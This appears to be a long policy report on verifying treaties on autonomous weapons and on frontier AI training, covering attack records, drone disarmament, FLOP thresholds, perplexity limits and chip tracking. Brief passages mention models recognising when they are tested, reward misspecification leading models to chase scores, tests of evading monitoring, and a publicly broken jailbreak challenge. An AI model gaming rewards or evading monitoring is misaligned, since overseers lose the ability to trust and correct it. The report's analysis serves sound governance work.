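The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its members to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. Under the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group, states should also review any modification with a "significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets. Stop Killer Robots wanted the word "significant" removed because it leaves room for permissive readings. A government could call an update minor and skip the review.

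Each state carries out its own reviews, and the draft only encouraged states to share their practices. A review may stop an honest army from fielding a bad weapon, but it gives a rival no proof. A July 2026 version would also have required the weapons' operation to be traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability could have left records for an outside investigator, but the experts dropped that requirement in September.

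Outsiders would learn more from declarations of equipment. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) suggests that states exchange photographs and dimensions of their remotely controlled weapons, as European governments agreed to exchange photographs and specifications of tanks and other heavy weapons. Inspectors could then compare the drones at a base with the list. They would learn the number and type of drones there, but not what software the drones ran, and a cheating state could keep undeclared drones elsewhere.

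A state that feared revealing its deployments could seal the list with a cryptographic code and open only the entries inspectors asked about. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed something similar for NATO and Soviet forces in 1990, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking attacks after they happen instead of trying to prove what a drone could do. Their system would work roughly like this:

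1. The operator's console records the video the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders an attack, a computer seals this record with a short code called a hash, the kind of seal that Philippe and Mian suggest for a disarming state's nuclear history.
3. A device whose design is open to everyone, which they call a "glass box", stores the hash and the time. It also sends them to a second glass box on the drone, which records when the weapon fired.
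4. Inspectors collect the hashes regularly. The army keeps the records.
5. Months later, once the information has lost its military value, inspectors ask for some of the records and check that they still produce the same hashes.

A matching hash would prove that nobody had altered the record since the attack. The two times would show that the order came before the shot, and the hash stored on the drone would show that the drone and the console had been in contact.

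Inspectors could check the attacks in a war with a fairly small sample. Suppose an army registered 5,000 attacks in a year and had no valid record of a human decision for 100 of them, or 2 per cent. If inspectors asked for 150 records at random, the chance of missing all 100 would be about 0.98^150, or 5 per cent. But the sample can include only registered attacks, so an army could cheat by using drones without glass boxes. Inspectors would then need other clues, and Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control.

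The records are weaker evidence of what the operator was thinking. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to distinguish soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. A video of someone pressing a button cannot show whether that person judged the target or accepted the computer's suggestion.

Another difficulty is that drones that destroy themselves in the attack also destroy the glass box on board. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before impact, but jamming often cuts the link at that moment. The console could still prove that a human had chosen a target before the link failed, but not that the drone hit that target. Altmann expects the equipment to cost very little compared with the weapons, which seems more likely for a large reusable aircraft than for a cheap disposable one. The scheme still needs testing, and Altmann acknowledges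 that nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat.

### Hardware that needs an operator

A drone could also have hardware that prevents it from firing without an operator's command. Mittelsteadt proposes that a state keep most of the drone's software secret but open the part that releases the weapon to inspectors. They would check that this part accepts firing orders only from a human-controlled source, either because it has no wiring to the drone's other computers or because a short, readable program blocks orders from them. The drone could still use secret AI to navigate.

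This would prove that the drone needed an outside command during the inspection, but the state could later replace the part or have a ground computer send the command in the operator's place. Inspectors could store a hash of the approved code and compare it at the next visit. Lamberth and Scharre suggest building the permitted code into a chip that nobody can rewrite, so that cheating would require changing the hardware. They also consider devices that alert inspectors whenever software changes, but warn that an innocent update just before a conflict could look like a violation.

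*A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes existing ways to check remotely which software a drone is running, including one that covers whole swarms. These methods protect the drone's owner against hackers, but under a treaty the owner would be the suspect and would have physical access to the drone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers adding tamper-resistant devices to the AI chips in military drones, but notes that if the devices only report, a state could stop the reporting and break its promise at any moment. The arrangement could still last if both sides wanted the checks and each could respond in kind to a violation.

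Armies would object most to the link. They are adding autonomy to drones largely because jamming cuts off the pilot, and a drone that cannot fire without a pilot is useless when jammed. The text that the CCW's experts agreed in September does not clearly call for such a link either. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said it does not read the text as requiring constant direct human control.

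### Limits on numbers or types

Lamberth and Scharre offer a way to avoid the software problem. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how capable their software is. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because inspectors could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Other limits could apply to weight, endurance or payload, which are hard to change quickly.

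Inspectors could verify such a limit more reliably than any of the other measures, because they can look for bomb bays, guns and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. Armies would also give up the most under it, since they would lose their remotely piloted drones as well. Altmann thinks a complete ban would be best for security and the easiest to verify, but considers it unattainable because some 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024. A limit on large types is more realistic, because soldiers can attach a grenade to a small civilian drone, which would make a ban on small ones easy to evade.

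### Inspecting the wreckage

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that it had chosen its own target. Several wrecked drones of the same kind had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their evidence, which The New York Times reported.

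That did not settle the matter, because a drone without an antenna could be following a preset route, as *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in Rzeczpospolita notes. Better evidence came from a small Nvidia computer that the Russians had not encrypted, which held images of the terrain and code showing which objects the drone had learned to attack, including propane tanks. An operator had apparently sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find a tank there, but it hit a nearby building.

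The findings come from one side in the war, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Its reporters saw the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that they were its product. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Nvidia said it could not track each device after resale. The computer is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars, so controlling its sale would be difficult.

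Under a treaty, an international team could do the same work with more authority. It could prove that a model of drone could choose targets, and sometimes that it had done so. A state could evade this by encrypting the drone's computer or making it erase itself, which would be much easier than hiding a factory. The team would also need the wreckage, which is hard to recover from enemy territory or the sea.

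### Disarming 10,000 drones

Suppose a treaty bans autonomous weapons and, like the TPNW, lets a state either disarm and then join or join and then disarm. Kestria, an invented state, has 10,000 drones that can attack autonomously:

- 6,000 are disposable and have no radio link. Kestria would destroy their warheads and crush the airframes and computers.
- 3,500 are reusable and can fly with or without a pilot. Kestria would remove the software that selects targets and fit a release mechanism that needs an operator, along with glass boxes.
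- 500 defend bases against incoming missiles. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such systems when humans are too slow to respond, provided a person supervises them, so Kestria would keep these.

If Kestria joined first, it might follow this calendar, assuming that its workshops could destroy 50 drones and convert 20 each working day.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2030 | The treaty takes effect for Kestria. Autonomous attacks become illegal, and the 6,000 disposable drones go into sealed storage |
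| 2 March 2030 | Last day to submit a plan, if the treaty copies the TPNW's 60 days |
| 1 April 2030 | Inspectors have counted the drones, and work begins |
| Mid-September 2030 | Kestria destroys the last disposable drone |
| Early December 2030 | Kestria converts the last reusable drone |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline |

The ten years that the TPNW allows for warheads would be far too long for the drones, most of which would be obsolete by then. The treaty would also need a standing council to approve the plan in March, because the next meeting of the parties might be two years away.

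If states disarmed before joining the treaty, no member would have autonomous weapons, but inspectors would be left with scrap metal and factory records. They could estimate how many disposable drones had existed, much as others did with South Africa's nuclear bombs, but they would learn little about what the reusable drones did before they were converted. Joining first would be better, because disarming takes only about a year and inspectors could count everything intact and examine the conversions as they happened.

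Either way, nobody could prove that Kestria had deleted every copy of its targeting software. If reinstalling it took ten minutes per drone, 50 technicians could restore all 3,500 in under 12 hours. If they also had to replace a locked part, and each drone took an hour, they would need about three days. The disposable drones would take longer to replace, but a factory that makes piloted drones could probably start making them again.

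Inspectors could catch some cheating with spot checks. If Kestria had altered one reusable drone in ten, a random sample of 30 would include at least one altered drone 96 per cent of the time. But a clean sample would not rule out alterations the following week. Gubrud and Altmann expected large-scale testing to reveal a secret programme, but Kestria finished its testing before it joined and would need new tests only as its enemies changed their equipment and camouflage. An employee might report a violation, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes whistleblower programmes as a likely key part of checking AI agreements.

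The conversion therefore fails Nitze's test, since a neighbour might discover the restored drones only when they attacked. If the neighbour had converted its own drones in the same way, it could restore them just as quickly, which would reduce the advantage of cheating. A neighbour that had never had such drones would be more exposed and could reasonably ask Kestria to destroy the 3,500 as well, but Kestria would then lose piloted drones that the treaty allows.

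### What an inspector could count

| Military use | What inspectors can count | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Disposable drones without a radio link | Airframes, warheads and computers | Undeclared stocks |
| Drones that work with or without a pilot | Airframes and weapon fittings | Which mode the army will use |
| Guns and missiles that defend ships and bases | Mounts and launchers | Whether the crew approves each shot |
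| Targeting software | Nothing specific to the use | The software's advice and how officers use it |
| AI in nuclear warning and command | Nothing specific to the use | The same |

Targeting software can contribute to a disaster even when the weapon is conventional. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. Tefera and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found that a targeting failure was the likely cause. The Pentagon's Maven system, made by Palantir, had used old data that still classed the school as a military compound. Neither counting Tomahawks nor examining the wreckage would have revealed the problem.

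A sealed record could preserve the data behind each recommendation and how long an officer spent reviewing it. After Minab, investigators could have used one to check how the school ended up on a target list. But such records would expose a country's intelligence, so most governments would probably show them only to their own investigators. Monitoring the software while it runs would be even harder, because the state under inspection controls the computers.

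*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that refuse any instruction that would break a chosen treaty. Such an agent might decline to pass on a target that no human had approved. However, other governments would still need to know that an army was using the agent they had examined, and they would need to confirm this again after the next update.

Nuclear command is even less open to inspection. Lamberth and Scharre say that limits on AI there would probably not be visible to an adversary. The Pentagon has planned to connect its nuclear command systems to a wider network that uses AI to analyse information for commanders. For these uses, a treaty could set rules and require each government to investigate its own failures, but it could give a rival little proof that anyone was following them.

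## What draft bans on frontier training would prohibit

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would have more to check under a training ban than under a rule about how soldiers use software. The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. They concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to sign such an agreement, and they describe the draft's numbers as best guesses.

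### The ban on superintelligence and its limits

Article I forbids parties from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) or letting anyone under their jurisdiction develop it. Article II defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a finished model against that definition, so the draft treats unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build ASI, whatever the developer intended.

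Articles II and IV set those limits in FLOP, the unit of training computation:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| A new model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| A new model, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| A new model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The last rule is mainly for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft allows people to run these models because governments could not stop them, but governments could stop a company from greatly improving the models.

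The main limit was already below the frontier when the draft appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI set the limit this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce ASI, and it compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, when the sensible thing is to brake.

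A developer training between the two thresholds must show the agreement's technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The developer may use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. The body can also grant exceptions, even above 10^24 operations, for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

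The approval rule would cover even inexpensive training runs. If a run at 10^24 FLOP costs $1 million, one at 10^22 FLOP costs about $10,000. A university in Brazil would need approval from both the US and Chinese governments for a run of that size.

Article III would make the two governments the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, appoints the head of the technical body and can veto its decisions. The council could admit other members but would not have to. Under Article XIV it could amend the agreement without the consent of the other parties, so France or India could be bound by rules it had never accepted. Every party would give up the same training, which makes this a prohibition treaty, but only two would govern it at first. The stated reasons are that the ban needs both powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly. Both are reasonable, but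 governments that resent the privileges of the five nuclear-weapon states are unlikely to welcome another treaty with two classes of members.

The remaining articles cover chips, inspections, disputes and action against violators. MIRI's *Summary* suggests reaching the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs in advance, and then test inspection methods together.

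### Why clusters above 16 chips need monitoring

Article V requires each party to put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs up to 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that the draft uses as its standard, so:

16 × 989 × 10^12 = 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

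10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about two years

Developers rarely keep their chips at full speed, but they can train in 8-bit arithmetic, which lets an H100 perform about twice as many operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the top speed, which again gives two years. At that rate, the 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, in about a week.

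A higher limit on unmonitored clusters would leave much less time:

| Unmonitored cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP at full use |
|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 117 days |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours |

Someone might try to avoid the rule by splitting a training run between small sites. Ten hidden clusters of 16 chips each would reach the limit in 73 days if they could work together without delays. The draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would first have to find them, and the draft acknowledges that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

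### The compute cap of 2023

Two years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had proposed a ban at the same level, 10^24 FLOP, and regulation from 10^21. It also prohibits possessing and using models above the limit. Read literally, it would have required governments to shut down GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. MIRI's draft lets existing models keep running, which makes it much easier for companies and their customers to accept.

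The two texts also differ in who must join. Miotti's treaty takes effect 60 days after any two states ratify it, so small states could start the ban on their own, as they did with the TPNW. That ban would probably cover no frontier developers. It would also have no inspectors, because the treaty leaves the inspectorate to later "good-faith negotiations", wording that resembles the NPT's unfulfilled promise on disarmament. MIRI's draft creates its institutions at once, but they cannot function without the two leading powers.

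### How a fixed threshold loosens

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump later revoked, set the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, and many with much less, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). The threshold was meant to cover the most powerful models, but it would not have covered most of a leading company's 2026 releases.

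The reason is that training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After *t* years, a developer could match a model that originally took *C* FLOP with only:

*C* ÷ 3^*t*

For a model at the 10^24 limit, this gives:

| Years after the agreement | FLOP needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
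|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

By the fifth year, a developer could match the model without asking anyone's permission. The danger is that the same limit would by then allow much more capable models, even if models at the limit were harmless at first, as the authors think. After five years, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, which would take 100,000 H100s about four weeks at full speed.

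The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limits, and Miotti's treaty requires a review at least once a year for this reason. But the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall too. If it fell by a factor of three a year, it would go from 16 chips to five after one year and to one after two and a half. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would need to monitor people's homes within about five years. MIRI thinks the recent trend is much faster than this rate.

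The draft's consensus voting rule makes this worse. It is meant to protect the limits by preventing either the United States or China from relaxing them alone. But a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time, and either government could block a tighter one. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A safer rule would lower the thresholds automatically each year unless both governments agreed to stop.

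### Banning research

Article VIII would restrict four kinds of research: better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to train outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body would decide which work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Parties could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would need an agency to punish violators. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

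The paper describes such restrictions as normally a bad idea but unavoidable, because steady progress would bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary computers. A single discovery could also bring several years' worth of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. An approach other than deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start. The argument is persuasive for a ban meant to last decades but weaker for a pause of a year or two, when governments could set the limits low enough to allow for the expected progress.

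Deciding what to prohibit would be difficult, because a more efficient way to train a model of protein structures might also work for a language model without its inventor knowing. The rule on chips would probably have the widest effects outside AI. Factories make smartphone processors and AI chips with some of the same processes, so a ban on improving those processes would hold back phones too. The stated hope of "negligible collateral damage outside of AI" seems optimistic for this part of the article.

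Some researchers who also want to slow AI down object that the restrictions would delay the safety work that the ban is supposed to make time for. They want to study the most capable models they can safely control, and perhaps use them as research assistants. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI may be neither trustworthy nor able to solve the problem, and that more capable systems would be more dangerous to use. The draft allows exceptions for safety evaluations, but these depend on the technical body, and either government can veto them. Much depends on how soon models become too dangerous to study, which nobody can yet measure well.

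The draft's precedents give it limited support. Biologists accepted limits on genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975, but only voluntarily. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The government tried to use this law in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. The draft also cites American export controls on cryptography, but strong encryption had spread around the world despite them by the time the government relaxed them in 1996.

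Another objection is that a state that tracks researchers and punishes publication could misuse those powers. The paper's reply is that a race to ASI could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This is a good reason to prefer the ban to the race, but a government that already jails its critics could still misuse the new powers.

Enforcement would depend partly on the small number of people who can do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps hundreds of them critical, so officials could interview many of them. They acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might escape notice.

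Their estimate also assumes that people do the research. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November 2026 that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of that year's OpenAI models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. When MIRI's researchers wrote their draft, existing models did not seem able to help much in building ASI, so letting people run them looked fairly safe. A ban adopted now would also have to control what existing models work on, which MIRI's researchers say is much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model.

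### Perplexity instead of FLOP

Pachocki made the remark in an essay proposing a different measure. Under his proposal, AI developers would agree on limits based partly on "perplexity" and would not exceed them until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. This would be a commitment between companies, but a treaty could use the same measure.

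Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Testers take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, average this over a long text and drop the minus sign. The result is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, using natural logarithms.

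GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on a test made from OpenAI's own code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems that the company had set them when they scored around 0.76. The company expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70.

A FLOP limit loosens as algorithms and data improve, but a perplexity limit would not, because those improvements lower a model's perplexity even if the amount of computation stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of the AI evaluation organization METR who considers perplexity a much better measure than computation alone for this reason.

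The measure misses the later stage of training, however. After a model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems, and this can make it far more capable without changing its perplexity. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the research group's capability index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it measured as over the two before. The change roughly coincided with the spread of such training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of that index, as IT之家 reported:

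| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that developers who cannot improve the first stage of training will rely more on reinforcement learning, and badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task. In Anthropic's tests, larger models also misbehaved less than smaller ones, though Kaplan cautions that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

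Developers could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would appear weaker than it was because it would predict ordinary text badly. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing development.

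Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models' capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, outside auditors working on site, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Both companies would be bound by the limits they are debating, so neither is neutral, but the figures support Kaplan on reinforcement learning.

For a treaty between rivals, FLOP has the advantage that inspectors can estimate it before a run begins, without seeing the model. Measuring perplexity requires access to the model and a secret test that no developer has trained on, and Pachocki acknowledges that companies now use different tests and data. Perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to lower a FLOP limit. Article XIII of MIRI's draft already allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits. If a run of 10^23 FLOP reached a loss that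 had once taken 3 × 10^23, training methods would have become three times as efficient, and the council would know how far to lower the limit.

### Giving up the chips on the way out

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. A party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording common in arms treaties. But Article XV adds a condition that MIRI does not readily find in earlier treaties. Before leaving, the state must either send its monitored chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the council approves, or destroy them.

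North Korea shows why they want this. It built a plutonium plant while it was a member of the NPT and kept the plant when it left. Chips would be even more useful to a departing state. A country that kept a million H100s could complete a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP in about nine days, with the chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

The United States and China seem unlikely to obey this rule. A government would leave a treaty like this one because it had decided it needed advanced AI, and the rule would also take away the chips that run its existing AI services. The council could not make either power comply, because each has a veto. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as placing important data centres in third countries or installing switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but their draft leaves these out. Without them, Article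 XV would mainly restrain smaller states, which could expect sanctions or worse if they kept their chips.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, worries that governments will not sign a ban they cannot leave. Finke considers a case in which the NATO states and China have accepted a limit on training computation and an outside country buys enough chips to catch up. Companies have built a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, which would give them time to respond before the outsider finished. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

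A state that left under MIRI's terms could not do this, because it would have no chips. Finke's terms are therefore easier for a leading power to accept, but the other members would get little warning if a state left simply because it wanted to race.

### When the ban should end

Finke examined the exit terms of earlier agreements, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement, and found none that specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end. A training ban needs such a rule more than a ban on nerve gas does, because most supporters of a training ban want the benefits of advanced AI once it is safe.

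Each simple condition that Finke considers has a serious weakness:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify but says nothing about safety, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race.
- If the ban ended after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep it could cause one. A good record with weak models would also prove little about stronger ones.
- A council of experts could judge the danger, but governments might weigh the risks differently and would resent being overruled.
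- A technical test could mislead. In one trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the ban for two years or end it.

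| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Finke, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Until an agency has compelling evidence that AI is safe | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Who can relax the limits | The agency | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, on conditions a new organisation proposes |
| Notice to leave | Six months | Twelve months | Four months |
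| Chips on leaving | No rule | Remove or destroy | No rule |

Scher and colleagues say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough. They would want a safety field with years of proven success, broad agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse, which they think could take decades. A limit on computation alone might not slow development for even five years, since at the rate in the table above the limit would loosen by a factor of 243 in that time.

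The two proposals also differ in what happens when governments disagree. MIRI's draft requires both the United States and China to agree before anyone can relax the ban, so either can keep it in place by refusing. Under Finke's, the parties must agree to extend the ban, so a single government that wants to resume training can let it expire by refusing to extend it.

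## Verifying a training ban, and undoing what a late joiner has built

A government that stops training frontier models will want proof that its rivals have stopped too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and checking that known chips are not used for forbidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first as dangerous training runs come to need fewer chips.

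If a leading power joins after years outside the ban, inspectors must also deal with what it has already built. Although it can scrap its chips, it cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The chips' locations are not always known, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million can be attributed to China, and many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which roughly limits the size of any hidden cluster.

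Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

| H100 chips | Power | What an outsider would see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
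| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

A cluster of 1,000 chips is too small for satellites to pick out but could reach 10^24 FLOP, the main limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in 12 days. Electricity records help little at that size, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. The suspected government may also control the utilities that own the records.

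These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the upper end would be hard to hide. Their figure for what satellites can detect rests on a single public analysis, so intelligence agencies may do better.

People are the other source of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the most ready to use because these need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears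 US Senate*. A treaty could offer similar rewards, but an informant in an authoritarian state would also need a way out of the country.

Some plans omit the search and cover only new chips, which will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the total. They do not trust voluntary declarations either, since China and the United States will each assume that the other is hiding chips.

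### Following new chips

New chips are easier to follow because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at a handful of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

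No system yet follows every AI chip from the factory to its final site. The closest is Fleet Intelligence, a tool that Nvidia introduced in 2025, which monitors more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5 per cent of the world total. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Customers install the software on their own servers, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch a chip off, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. The tool can help an honest company prove where its chips are, but a government determined to cheat could run the servers without it.

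American law does not yet require chipmakers to track their products. In March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It was still a bill in December, when several lawmakers wanted to attach such proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

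A better check would time a chip's reply to a trusted server. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its private cryptographic key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time must be less than 150 kilometres away. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look closer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this method as highly effective and think exporters could introduce it within about a year. But it shows little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can answer from somewhere else.

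Physical inspections already exist, and a criminal case shows how someone might fool them. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe an alleged scheme in which non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers replaced servers that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment runs. They also suggest asking owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips, which nobody has tried for export controls.

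Avellar and Grunewald designed their methods to catch smugglers who evade a government. Verifying a treaty would also require catching governments, which can forge customs papers and order companies to cooperate. The strongest evidence would come from records that the suspected government does not control, such as a chip factory's list of serial numbers. Such records would work well for a country that imports its chips, but less well for China, which also makes its own.

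### Telling training from ordinary use

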